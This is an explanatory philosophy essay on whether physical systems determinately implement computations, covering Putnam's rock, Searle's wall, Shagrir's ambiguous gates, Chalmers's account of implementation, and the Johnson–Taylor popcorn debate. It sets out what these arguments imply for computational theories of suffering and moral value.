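# Whether physical states map cleanly onto morally relevant computations, and what follows if they do not

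## What the question asks

Some philosophers, and a fair number of people concerned about animal and machine welfare, hold that what matters morally about a physical system is the computation it carries out. On this view, pain is bad because of the pattern of processing that makes it up, and the same pattern would be just as bad in silicon as in a brain. The view requires some way to determine which computations a physical system carries out. Michael Johnson, a consciousness researcher whose work led to the founding of the Qualia Research Institute, doubts that one exists and uses a bag of popcorn as his example.

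Suppose somebody shakes a bag of popcorn, and the kernels pass through a long series of arrangements. A table could pair these arrangements, in order, with the states of a program that simulates the brain of a sleepy cat. Under that table, the popcorn has simulated the cat. Another table could pair the same arrangements with the states of a program that simulates suffering on the scale of several genocides. Under that table, the person shaking the bag has done something monstrous. Johnson sees no principled way to choose between the tables.

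The following July, Johnson (2017) used the case again in *Against Functionalism* and asked whether the person who shook the bag had tortured anyone. He wrote that someone who thinks computation is what counts has to answer both yes and no. He admits that this sounds like a ridiculous edge case, but he thinks every physical system, brains included, can be interpreted as freely as the popcorn. Hilary Putnam had earlier argued that almost any system admits a mapping of this kind, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises his argument.

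### The exchange of 2016

Johnson took the popcorn example from *Principia Qualia*, his short book on consciousness, and argued over it with a critic in the comments under his December 2016 post announcing the book. According to the Qualia Research Institute's wiki page *PrincipiaQualia*, the book treats valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, as a well-defined physical property. Johnson addressed the post to effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, and complained that those who set out to reduce suffering had no clear definition of it. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied by defending the computational view. She said only that she thought the view had a reasonable version, not that it was clearly right.

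Her example was a Python program running on a computer. A physicist could describe everything the machine does without mentioning the program, but the program is still there, and if one of its variables had a different value, the screen might show something else. Johnson agreed with all of this, and neither of them thought that computations move atoms in ways that physics leaves out. But he denied that anything determines which program a physical system is running, and he used the popcorn to illustrate this.

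Johnson argued that no frame-invariant mapping between physics and computation exists, even in theory. A mapping is frame-invariant if it comes out the same whichever description one starts from. He concluded that anyone who bases moral value on computations will contradict themselves, and should define value in physical terms instead.

Taylor answered that a principled mapping might exist, perhaps one based on how a system would behave if the computation had gone differently. She thought it made sense to keep looking. If the search failed, she would accept that judgements about which systems run which computations are complicated in the way that human values are, and she would tolerate some ethical concepts that lack sharp boundaries but remain usable.

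Johnson also asked what would follow if there were no clean mapping, and how serious a problem that would be. He thought it would be a large problem for people who locate ethics at the level of computation, and even larger once they started discussing how to optimise the universe. Taylor agreed that the problem would be large, though she expected people to reach better and better approximations with effort.

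### Computation, implementation and interpretation

A *physical state* is a condition that matter can be in, such as a light switch's lever being up or down. A *computation* is an abstract process defined by its states and the rules for moving between them, whatever the system running it is made of. A simple example is a machine with two states, 0 and 1, that changes to the other state on every input. An *interpretation* is a particular assignment of the machine's states to physical states, for instance "down is 0, up is 1". A physical system *implements* a computation when it carries that computation out. Under this interpretation, the switch implements the two-state machine because each flick moves the lever to the other position, as the machine's rule requires.

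Even here, someone interpreting the lever has to group its physical states before labeling them. The lever can rest at slightly different angles, and its atoms are never in quite the same places twice, so "up" and "down" must each cover a great many exact conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes the general problem. Physical descriptions usually allow uncountably many states and computational ones at most countably many, so most accounts either group the physical states or use only some of them.

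The choice of labels makes no difference for the switch. If we swap them, so that down is 1 and up is 0, the switch still implements the same machine, because the rule treats both states alike. For logic gates, the choice can matter. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses the example of an electronic gate that works with two voltages, 0 and 5. The gate outputs 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 otherwise.

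| Voltages (inputs → output) | If 5 volts means TRUE | If 0 volts means TRUE |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 → 5 | TRUE, TRUE → TRUE | FALSE, FALSE → FALSE |
| 5, 0 → 0 | TRUE, FALSE → FALSE | FALSE, TRUE → TRUE |
| 0, 5 → 0 | FALSE, TRUE → FALSE | TRUE, FALSE → TRUE |
| 0, 0 → 0 | FALSE, FALSE → FALSE | TRUE, TRUE → TRUE |

The middle column is the logical function AND, and the right-hand column is OR. The gate is electrically the same in both. *From Maps to Metabolism* concludes that the function a system computes always depends on the mapping an observer brings to it, and that computational structure therefore cannot ground consciousness. The gate alone does not establish this. Both readings fit what the gate does with every possible input, and the claim that a gate computes either AND or OR is much weaker than the claim that a bag of popcorn computes anything at all.

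The mathematics of computation doesn't help us choose a reading, because it consists of definitions of abstract machines and theorems about them, and doesn't specify when a physical system implements one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of computational implementation. In *On implementing a computation*, David Chalmers (1994) proposed that a physical system implements a computation when its states cause one another in the pattern set by the computation's rules. Other philosophers propose stricter or looser conditions. The right condition must be stricter than "a computer can model it", because hydrologists can model a river on a computer, and it doesn't follow that the river is computing anything.

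### Why functionalists need an answer

Whether physical states map cleanly onto computations would not matter to ethics if experiences were simply physical events in particular materials. Suppose that pain were just the firing of C-fibres, the nerve fibres that philosophers typically use as an example. We could then find out whether an animal was in pain by looking for firing C-fibres, without asking which computation they implement.

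Functionalists reject that picture. Functionalism is the view that a system's mental states are fixed by what its parts do and how they interact. It allows the same mental state to occur in quite different substrates if they are organised in the right way, as *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) explains. Computationalism is the version of functionalism stated in terms of computation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) says that computationalism is probably the dominant view among computer scientists, and that conflating it with functionalism causes a good deal of confusion. Johnson's popcorn example is aimed at computationalism, although the title of his essay names functionalism. Taylor says in *a review of principia qualia*, which she wrote some years after the exchange, that she broadly agrees with functionalism, with some objections.

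The Qualia Research Institute points out that if consciousness is entirely a matter of computation, then what a physical system computes determines which experiences it has, including whether it suffers. If suffering is bad, as most people believe, then the moral value of what happens in the system depends on which computations it implements. Two people who interpret the same system as implementing different computations will then disagree about how much suffering it contains. If neither has made a mistake, no further fact about the system can settle the disagreement.

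How much trouble the popcorn example causes a functionalist depends on what she accepts as an input or an output. *How to Interpret a Physical System as a Mind*, an essay by Brian Tomasik on his website Reducing Suffering, uses a distinction from the philosopher Ned Block. "Chauvinist" functionalism accepts only certain kinds of inputs and outputs, such as nerve firings and the movements of an animal's body. "Liberal" functionalism accepts anything that preserves the computation's logical structure. A chauvinist can dismiss the popcorn because it has neither nerves nor limbs, but she must then also dismiss a complete digital emulation of a human being, which has no biological inputs or outputs either. Tomasik leans towards the liberal version, so he still has to deal with the popcorn example.

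His essay also states most plainly where the difficulty lies. A theory that identifies pain with C-fibres goes straight from physics to moral value. Functionalism takes two steps because, he writes, it "maps from physics to computations to moral value". He writes c(p, i) for the computation that physical system p carries out under interpretation i, and V(c) for the moral value of computation c. The value of a system under a single interpretation is then V(c(p, i)).

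People can agree about which computations a brain performs and still disagree about which of them matter morally. Tomasik and Eliezer Yudkowsky both hold computationalist views, but Tomasik believes that non-human animals suffer a great deal, while Yudkowsky is confident that they do not, because they lack higher-order reasoning. Johnson cites this disagreement as proof that functionalists cannot settle even the easy cases. But the two disagree about which computations count, and they could still do so if they agreed about every computation in a dog's brain.

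The popcorn example raises a problem at an earlier step, the one from physics to computations. Even if p is fixed and everyone uses the same V, the value can range from that of a dozing cat to that of a catastrophe, depending on i. Johnson and Taylor disagree about this step, so they would still disagree even if they fully agreed about which computations are good or bad.

### What "clean" can mean

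A clean mapping is a rule that settles, for every physical system and every describer, which computations the system implements. Johnson and Taylor both use the word "clean", and they do not always have the same failure in mind. When Johnson denies that a clean mapping exists, he means that no interpretation is the right one for everybody. When Taylor says that she could live without one, she means, at least to begin with, that the truth about implementation may be too complicated for a simple rule to capture. There are three separate things to ask for:

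- There is one correct answer, whoever describes the system. (The answer can be a list. A laptop may run a browser and a music player at once.)
- A short rule gives the answer.
- People can apply the rule with feasible effort.

Using a simple rule to interpret what a machine computes does not guarantee a single correct answer. Reducing Suffering gives the example of a machine that takes in 0001 and 0001 and puts out 0010. If we read the digits in the usual way, it has added 1 and 1 to get 2. If we read them from right to left, it has turned 8 and 8 into 4. If we instead swap the meanings of "0" and "1", it has turned 14 and 14 into 13. All three rules are simple, and this one operation does not show which is correct. However, Tomasik thinks that the way a longer program operates rules out many of the alternatives.

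There can also be one correct answer that is easy to find but follows from no short rule. In a telephone directory, each subscriber has one number that anybody can look up, but no formula derives the numbers from the names. The facts about which computations a physical system implements could be similar, with a correct answer for every nervous system and machine but no principle that generates the answers. A list of these answers would be ugly as a theory, but people could still use it to settle arguments.

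Even when a short rule gives the one correct answer about what a system is computing, applying that rule may not be feasible. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Johnson quotes at length, credits the best-known example to his former student Andy Drucker. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on scrambled data without unscrambling it. Suppose a computer simulates somebody's brain in this form and the only copy of the key is in another galaxy. Assume there is one correct answer about what the machine is computing. The rule for finding it is short (decrypt the data, then look), but applying it without the key is practically impossible. Nine years after the popcorn exchange, Taylor took up the same kind of case under her online name, jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, arguing that if digital computers can be conscious,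 so can encrypted versions of them.

One can also argue against Johnson on grounds of effort. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, the later reply that gave his example its name, argues that all three thought experiments fail on grounds of computational complexity. It takes no position on consciousness.

### Four responses

Some philosophers look for an objective rule for what a system computes. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), for instance, accepts that symbols assigned from outside depend on an observer and looks for structure that belongs to the system itself. Tomasik would count every interpretation of a system but give less weight to the contrived ones. Johnson would locate moral value in physical properties, and the abstract of Johnson's *A Paradigm for AI Consciousness* (2024) still calls atoms a sturdier basis for consciousness than bits.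 Taylor would rely on inexact judgements about what a system computes if the search for a rule fails.

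## Why one physical system seems to run many computations

The case against a clean mapping consists of two arguments that are easy to confuse. According to the triviality argument, nearly every physical system implements nearly every computation, so a rock runs whatever a brain runs. The conclusion of the argument from computational indeterminacy is only that some systems implement several computations at once. Few philosophers now accept the conclusion of the triviality argument. Indeterminacy is harder to rule out, because it remains under the stricter definitions of implementation that philosophers adopt to avoid triviality.

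### The simple mapping account

The triviality argument starts from the *simple mapping account* of computation. On this account, a physical system implements a computation if there is some way to group its physical states and pair the groups with the computation's states so that the system moves from group to group as the computation's rules require.

Curtis-Trudel states the condition exactly in *Computation in Context*. Let f map each group of physical states to a state of the computation. Suppose the computation's rules lead from state m1 to state m2. Then whenever the system is in a group p1 with f(p1) = m1, it must next enter a group p2 with f(p2) = m2.

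The light switch and a laptop both pass this test. The account needs only a structure-preserving map, a familiar mathematical idea, and it works for almost any kind of abstract machine. In *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, Paul Schweizer (2019) defends it partly by arguing that computer scientists already work this way. They will model a parking-ticket dispenser or a traffic-light controller as an abstract machine without asking what its designer intended or how its parts causally interact.

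But the account puts no limit on how anyone may sort the physical states. Putnam's argument depends on that freedom.

### Putnam's construction

Putnam was among the first to propose functionalism but turned against it twenty years later. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he set out to prove that every ordinary open system (one exposed to outside influences) implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes the proof at length before attacking it.

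At each instant between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock is in some *maximal state*, which is its complete physical condition. We can call the set of all the maximal states it passes through in the first minute s1, the set for the second minute s2, and so on up to s7. Now suppose an automaton has two states, A and B, and always switches from one to the other. Starting in A, it goes through the sequence ABABABA over seven steps.

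Putnam defines A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and B as "s2 or s4 or s6". At 12:00 the rock is in s1, so it is in A. At 12:01 it enters s2, so it is in B, and at 12:02 it enters s3 and is back in A. By 12:07 the rock has gone through ABABABA, as the automaton's rule requires.

Nothing about the rock favours this automaton over others. We could just as well define "green" as "s1 or s4 or s7", "amber" as "s2 or s5" and "red" as "s3 or s6". Under these definitions, the rock also ran the program of a simple traffic light during the same seven minutes.

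| Minute starting | Physical state | Two-state automaton | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | green |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | amber |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | red |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | green |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | amber |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | red |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | green |

For a longer program, we divide the seven minutes into shorter intervals, but the method stays the same. We list the program's states in order, pair each one with an interval of the rock's history, and group the rock's states that share a label. All the structure comes from whoever draws up the table, since the rock provides only states that differ from one another.

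The argument assumes that the rock never returns to exactly the same maximal state. If it did, that state might fall under both A and B, and the labels would clash. Putnam's Principle of Noncyclical Behavior rules this out. He supports the principle by pointing out that radiation from natural clocks reaches every such system and leaves it slightly different from moment to moment. Chalmers suspects that signals from several sources might sometimes cancel out, but he grants the principle because a proof that covered only systems that never repeat a state would be alarming enough.

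Putnam also assumes that electromagnetic and gravitational fields vary continuously. He needs this to argue that being in A *causes* the rock to enter B, where otherwise one would merely come after the other. Someone who knew the rock's state, and everything acting on it from outside, could work out what it would do next. (Chalmers replies that a slightly different environment would have knocked the rock off this track, so it never followed the automaton's rules reliably.)

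The automaton in the proof takes no inputs, whereas a word processor has to respond to the keys its user presses. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) explains how adding inputs affects the proof. If anything that plays the right part can serve as an input, we can treat inputs much like further internal states, and the proof still works. If only certain physical things can serve, such as nerve impulses, then a rock still matches a brain in everything that happens inside, and only the inputs and outputs distinguish them. That amounts to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is a matter of responding to stimuli in the right way, which functionalists had hoped to improve on. So the proof's full conclusion still applies to the views of liberal functionalists such as Tomasik, while chauvinists avoid it but have to say that what goes on inside a head makes no difference.

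Finally, Putnam needs the simple mapping account because it allows "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" to count as one state. These four regions need not have anything in common beyond the label. Many readers feel that this is the illegitimate step. Chalmers looks for the fault elsewhere, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out such states.

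The idea is older than Putnam's proof. In the 1970s the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss described a bucket of water standing in the sun and suggested that the water has the functional organisation of a human being if its states are sorted in a suitable way. Johnson's popcorn is a similar example.

### Searle's wall

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind his back was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. He reasoned that so many molecules move about in a wall that some pattern in their movements must have the same form as the program. By this reasoning, a big enough wall would run any program, including whatever program the brain runs.

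Searle gives no proof, but Jack Copeland later supplied one, which Shagrir summarises. Copeland describes a machine built from registers, the small stores in which a processor keeps the numbers it is working on. He then shows that any object with enough distinguishable parts, such as Searle's wall, fits this description under some labelling, provided that a register may correspond to different parts at different moments. Copeland took this as a reason to reject the definition of implementation, and he proposed a stricter one. His proof also shows that the problem isn't peculiar to Putnam's method, which labels the whole rock minute by minute rather than labelling its parts.

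Curtis-Trudel gives a more general recipe that needs only two assumptions. The first is that any physical system passes through at least a countable infinity of exact states, so we can always sort them into as many groups as the computation has states. The second is the standard result in logic that if two collections have the same number of members, we can pair them off and carry any structure on one over to the other. This argument is shorter than Putnam's but shows less. It defines "transitions" among the wall's states by copying them from the program, and those need not be the changes the wall goes through, whereas Putnam starts from what the rock did.

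If triviality were true, many ordinary scientific predictions and explanations would fail. Curtis-Trudel considers a robot in an obstacle course. Knowing which path-finding algorithm it runs ought to help us predict its route, but that knowledge is no help if the robot runs every such algorithm at once. Similarly, an engineer might explain that a laptop needs time proportional to n² to sort n numbers because it uses selection sort, and that with mergesort the time would grow only as n log n. That explanation fails if the laptop is using both. Since engineers do predict and explain things this way, these cases are stronger evidence against the simple mapping account than against the idea that physical systems compute.

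Searle partly agrees. He thinks a tighter definition, perhaps one that requires causal relations among the program's states, could probably stop the wall from running WordStar. But he says this would not affect his main point, that computation is observer-relative. Computational states, he writes, "are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics". A heart, by contrast, pumps blood whether or not anyone thinks of it as a pump. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but not of just any material, because it must produce a certain physical effect. Computers are different because 0 and 1 are not physical features like mass.

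Not everyone who accepts this finds it troubling. Curtis-Trudel compares computing with counting, using an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. Someone who is handed a pile of playing cards and asked for the number cannot answer until they know whether to count cards or packs, because the pile contains fifty-two cards but only one pack. Counting is still not trivial, because once we choose to count cards, only fifty-two is right. Similarly, once we choose how to label a machine's states, it may be a fact that the machine is running mergesort.

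This seems a good answer for computer science. It helps much less in ethics, because we can't settle whether an animal is in pain by talking it over, as we can settle whether we are counting cards or packs. Percy (2024) applies this objection to consciousness in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* If an outside observer's perspective determined which computation a brain carried out, and the computation determined the experience, then one person could change whether another was conscious just by taking a different perspective on his brain. The brain can't be its own observer either, because a point of view is what the theory set out to explain.

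Still, Searle has not shown that *every* definition of computation lets an observer decide what a system computes. If we say that a system computes when its states cause one another in a certain pattern, then whether the pattern is there seems to be a matter of fact. To keep his conclusion, Searle needs a reason to think that one system can contain several such patterns, and that the physical facts don't determine which one it computes.

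### One gate, two functions

Logic gates provide that reason. The two-voltage gate from the previous section is AND or OR depending on which voltage counts as 1. Each reading would still have held if the inputs had been different, so neither depends on a trick like Putnam's.

This need not trouble a functionalist. Both readings sort the voltages into the same two groups and differ only in what they call them. She can say that the gate has one causal pattern, which logicians call by two names, and that a mind depends on the pattern.

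Shagrir describes a device for which this answer fails. Its inputs and output each have three voltage levels: low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. To read the device as an ordinary logic gate, we must divide the three levels into two groups, and we can group medium with either low or high. In both readings the upper group means 1, so high voltage always means 1.

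| Inputs → output | Line between medium and high | Line between low and medium |
|---|---|---|
| high, high → high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, medium → medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low → medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium → medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low → medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low → low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The order of the inputs makes no difference. The device is an AND gate if the line is drawn between medium and high, and an OR gate if it is drawn between low and medium. This time the two readings group the physical states differently, so swapping names will not turn one into the other.

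The device also satisfies the restrictions that philosophers have used against Putnam. Its outputs depend causally on its inputs for all nine combinations. Each group is an unbroken range of one physical quantity, unlike "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7". Engineers divide voltages into ranges this way whenever they build digital hardware.

Shagrir describes two relatives of this gate. One outputs a high voltage if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. It computes exclusive-or (1 when exactly one input is 1) with the upper line and OR with the lower line. If we feed the same pair of inputs to this gate and the original one, the two gates form a small adding machine under the upper line. Two high inputs produce a high output from the original gate and a medium output from its relative, so 1 and 1 give "10", which is two in binary. Under the lower line, both gates are OR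 gates and the same voltages give "11", so the machine doesn't add.

The other variant outputs high if both inputs are high, low if either is low, and medium otherwise. It is an AND gate whether we count medium as 0 or as 1. But when both inputs are medium, it turns two 0s into a 0 on the first reading and two 1s into a 1 on the second. So even people who agree about which program a machine is running can disagree about which state the program is in. That could matter if one state amounted to pain and another did not.

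These machines are tiny, but Shagrir thinks the result extends to larger ones. He argues that for any complex automaton, we could build a physical system that implements both it and a different automaton with the same number of gates and the same amount of memory. This would be a costly and inefficient way to build a computer, but probably a feasible one. He allows that most systems may implement only one automaton of their full size. He concludes that what a system's states represent helps determine which of its automata counts as its computation.

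### The multiple-computations theorem

Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, argue that indeterminacy follows from the way physics describes anything larger than a particle, so it is not limited to specially designed gates like Shagrir's. Their theorem, a modest version of Putnam's, states that a system complex enough to compute implements more than one computation at the same time. They apply it to the brain.

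The reasoning comes from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that connects the behaviour of molecules with quantities such as temperature. The exact condition of a gas at one moment is its *microstate*. A *macrostate* is a set of microstates that agree in some respect, such as how the energy is spread among the molecules. There are infinitely many ways to divide the possible microstates into macrostates. An instrument that measures position divides them in one way, and an instrument that measures voltage in another. Each microstate belongs to one macrostate in every division, and nothing about the microstate makes one division more correct than the others.

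Hemmo and Shenker say a computation needs both dynamics, which is the way the microstate changes under the laws of physics, and a value assignment, in which somebody picks out certain macrostates and calls them 0 and 1. An engineer who builds a computer settles the dynamics but leaves the value assignment open. Shagrir's dividing line is a small example, since medium can be grouped with either low or high to form different macrostates.

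They can also explain why a laptop doesn't *seem* to run many programs. People are physical systems too, and their senses respond to only some macrostates. We notice the letters on the screen, but other features of the same machine may follow regular patterns that are just as real and that we never notice.

Applied to a brain, the theorem leads to what Hemmo and Shenker call the many-minds problem. If a mind is a computation that the brain implements, and the brain implements several, then it seems to have several minds. These would be whole minds in one whole brain, not different parts of the brain doing different jobs, yet each of us appears to have only one mind. Hemmo and Shenker avoid this problem by identifying kinds of mental state with kinds of physical state, which gives up the functionalist claim that it doesn't matter what material a mind is made of.

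The theorem relies on the earlier examples more than it seems to. Infinitely many divisions into macrostates yield infinitely many computations only if any division counts, which Hemmo and Shenker assume by adopting the simple mapping account as a working hypothesis. For stricter accounts, they cite examples already in the literature, including Shagrir's. They mainly add an explanation, which is that physics alone doesn't favour any way of grouping states, so anyone who wants a favoured grouping must get it from somewhere else. They leave open how many groupings of a real brain would pass a strict test.

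### Boundaries, inputs and meanings

Grouping is not the only thing left open. Percy lists three choices that someone has to make before a piece of the world implements any particular algorithm:

- where the system stops and its environment begins;
- which features of the system are its inputs and outputs;
- what the states of those inputs and outputs mean.

The AND/OR gate shows that the computation we find depends on what we take the physical states to mean. It also depends on which states we treat as inputs and outputs. In the adding machine, someone who reads both output wires finds addition, while someone who reads only the first finds an AND gate.

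Percy gives the most detailed account of where a computation's boundary lies. In Percy's example, a blind person types a mathematical question into a laptop, which displays it, and a robot reads the screen, works out the answer and speaks it aloud. We would normally say that the laptop's algorithm ends at the screen, but for this user the algorithm that matters runs from the keyboard to the robot's voice. The signal's passage from electronics to light and then to sound doesn't show that there are two algorithms, because the laptop itself may use magnetism in its disk and light in its fibre-optic parts, and nobody divides it up for that reason. There is no natural boundary to rely on either. A grandfather clock's hands respond very slightly to dust and nearby electrical fields, and the clock can't be fully isolated because no shield blocks gravity. We call it a clock because we choose to ignore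 such outside effects.

The choice of boundary seems less worrying than the other choices at first, because it can be true both that the laptop runs one algorithm and that the laptop with the robot runs a longer one. But it makes minds hard to count. If a brain runs an algorithm that suffices for consciousness, the brain together with its spectacles may run one as well, and so may the brain without a few of its cells. Percy thinks a computational theory must then accept many overlapping conscious beings, weaken the claim that any material will do, or weaken the claim that the algorithm explains what the system does. Percy does not regard the theory as refuted, and allows that a more complex algorithm, which nobody has yet specified, might avoid the problem.

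The same pattern in a computer's memory can represent different numbers. If eight memory cells hold the pattern 11000001, it is 193 when read as an ordinary binary number and −63 under the usual convention for numbers that may be negative. A program that treats it as 193 will behave differently from one that treats it as −63, so the rest of the machine narrows the possible readings. But Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, argues that it never narrows them to one. In his view, a computer cannot have an unambiguous thought even about a number, and we think it can because the keyboard and screen restrict us to one convention, while other conventions yield different, equally valid computations in the same run.

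In *Universe creation on a computer*, McCabe (2018) argues this way against the idea that we might be living in a simulation. He claims that no objective relation ties a digital simulation to the thing it simulates. When a computer simulates a galaxy, the electrical states in its memory represent stars only under someone's interpretation. McCabe infers that the simulation exists only as a physical process in the computer's parts, and that nobody could live inside one.

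McCabe's conclusion goes further than his argument supports. A functionalist can hold that a simulated brain has experiences because the machine's own states cause one another in the pattern that makes up a mind, not because the simulation represents a brain. That pattern can be present whether or not anyone interprets it as representing something. McCabe's argument therefore counts against functionalism only if the pattern is as open to interpretation as the representation, and Shagrir's gates suggest that it sometimes is.

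### How much each argument would prove

If the triviality argument is sound, and running the right computation is enough for having a mind, then rocks, chairs and hurricanes have minds. Putnam and Searle expect us to find this absurd and to reject the claim that the right computation is enough, though a panpsychist could accept the conclusion.

If every object implemented every computation, whatever anyone did to it, then in Tomasik's notation the values of V(c(p, i)) across all interpretations i would be the same for a child with a burnt hand, the same child asleep, and a brick. Unless something besides implementation distinguished these cases, no action could make the world better or worse.

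None of this follows from the weaker claim that everything computes *something*. Chalmers grants that a rock implements a one-state automaton. Shagrir agrees that this is harmless, because the rock and the laptop still implement different automata.

Indeterminacy does not remove those differences either. A system that implements two computations can still map cleanly onto them, because a complete description of what it computes can list both. Functionalists face a problem when both computations are candidates for the system's mental life. They must then find a further fact that determines which one it is, or accept that the system has two minds where there seemed to be one.

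It is unclear how often that would happen. Shagrir argues that one can build a machine that runs a given program together with another of the same size. It doesn't follow that the other program would be a mind, and most ways of wiring many gates together presumably don't produce one. His examples also don't show that brains contain parts like his three-level gates. To get a case like Johnson's popcorn from Shagrir's gates, one would have to show that a single system can satisfy a strict definition of implementation for two minds with very different experiences.

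## The view that an objective rule can be found

Chalmers has worked out a strict definition of implementation in more detail than anyone else who responded to Putnam's challenge. He and Putnam disagree about how strict the requirements should be for mapping physical states to computational ones.

### Transitions that never happen

Putnam's mapping is correct for a single run, since B came next whenever the rock was in A during those seven minutes. But a rule such as "A leads to B" also covers cases that never occur. Chalmers compares it with the law of gravity, which would not be a law if it held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today. He therefore requires counterfactual robustness, meaning that if the system were in A, however it had got there, it would go into B.

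The rock would not meet this requirement even in perfectly steady surroundings, because most automata have states that a given run never enters. Suppose the automaton also has a rule that C leads to A, but the run never enters C. Putnam's mapping then assigns no physical state to C. The mapping reproduces a *trace*, the list of states from one run, and many different automata could produce the same trace.

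Chalmers goes on to repair Putnam's construction himself, and the repair is cheap. It needs a *clock*, which is a part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, which is a part that stays in whatever position it starts in. Suppose the rules are that A leads to B, B leads to A, and C leads to A. We can label the combined states of clock and dial as follows:

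| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | A | B | A |

In the actual run, the dial is at 1 and C never occurs. But if the dial had been at 2, the system would have started in C and gone to A, as the rules require. An automaton with more unused states needs more dial positions. Chalmers thinks that most physical objects contain a clock and a dial (marks on a rock could serve as the dial), so counterfactual robustness alone hardly restricts anything.

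He blames the type of automaton. Without inputs, an automaton follows a fixed path until it starts repeating itself, and a clock can imitate any fixed path. Inputs make the paths branch, so a clock alone can no longer imitate them.

However, a system that records every input can still implement an automaton trivially. Each history of inputs leaves the system in a different state, and we can label that state as the one the automaton would reach after the same inputs. Chalmers imagines one machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another that checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. If we add a dial and an input record to the first machine, it implements the second. He finds this result counterintuitive but sees no easy way around it as long as the automaton's states have no internal structure.

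### States with parts

His solution is the *combinatorial-state automaton*. Its state is a list of values, such as [1, 0, 1], with one for each component. Its rules specify how each component's next value depends on the components' current values and any inputs. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system, and the regions affect one another as the rules require for every combination of values.

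This is much harder to satisfy by accident. Three components that can each be 0 or 1 have eight combinations, and each combination must lead to a particular one of the eight. If we picked the successors at random, we would get all eight right about once in 17 million attempts. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) does the same calculation for a thousand components with ten values each. The system must then satisfy at least 10^1000 conditionals, one for each combination, and each conditional picks out one successor from 10^1000. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of states would satisfy them all at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000).

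That figure describes an arbitrary mapping, whereas Putnam chose his mapping to fit. Choosing the mapping helps much less with this automaton. Someone who wants to show that a wall implements it can group the states of each region however they like, but they have only a thousand groupings to adjust, and the groupings must work together for all 10^1000 combinations. Chalmers admits that nobody can strictly prove that the wall doesn't implement the automaton, since every proton might have an infinitely rich internal structure. He thinks anyone who relies on this possibility needs a remarkably strong argument.

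The input record no longer works either. If each of three components records only its own past, the first component's next state can depend only on its own record and the input, but the automaton's rules will usually make it depend on the other two components as well. To get around this, every component would have to record the states of all three. Each record would then triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original length. An imitation brain built this way would become larger than the universe within a fraction of a second of simulated time.

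Chalmers thinks these impossibly large systems should not count as implementations, but admits that his definition doesn't exclude them. He suggests requiring that a uniform causal mechanism underlie each transition, or that each part be causally relevant, but leaves the details to future work. This gap matters for a definition meant to hold in every conceivable world, but makes little difference when judging whether a real object, such as a bag of popcorn, is suffering.

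The demand for separate regions causes a more practical problem. An ordinary computer with virtual memory moves data around as space becomes free, so a component of a program may have no fixed location. Chalmers can't just drop the demand, because without some such condition any system that implements the corresponding automaton *without* parts would also implement the one with parts. He considers a two-stage definition, in which the computer implements a more complex automaton whose pointers record where everything is, and that automaton is related purely mathematically to the program. His rule already excludes the rock, but it is unfinished for cases like this.

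### Taylor's rule

In response to Johnson's popcorn example, Taylor proposed that a physical system P embeds a computation C if and only if P would have behaved differently had C taken different values. This rule doesn't mention regions or groupings. A pocket calculator that displays 12 as the sum of 7 and 5 satisfies the rule, because it would have displayed 13 if the sum had been 13. The popcorn doesn't embed the sleepy cat's program, because it would have landed in the same places whatever the program had done.

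Johnson replied that we could reinterpret P instead of changing it. If the cat's program had gone differently, we could write a new table pairing the same arrangements of kernels with the program's new states, and the popcorn would match again. This reply uses different tables for the actual and imagined cases. Chalmers's definition forbids that because it requires one mapping to cover every case. Taylor could forbid it too, but she would then have to say which mappings are allowed, and her rule was attractive because it seemed to avoid that question.

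The calculator example also raises a difficulty, because a deterministic program with a fixed input has only one possible result. Asking what would have happened if it had produced another means reasoning about a mathematical impossibility, such as 7 and 5 adding up to 13. Taylor called such suppositions *logical counterfactuals*. She agreed that they are confusing but thought there was plenty of room for better theories of them.

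Johnson expected logical counterfactuals to remain intractable. He argued that we need a clean mapping between computation and matter to say what a change in the computation would mean for the matter, and the rule was supposed to provide that mapping. The rule is therefore circular unless someone can explain logical counterfactuals independently. Taylor replied that it is hard to prove a negative. Johnson had not shown that no such explanation could exist, so the reply is fair, though limited.

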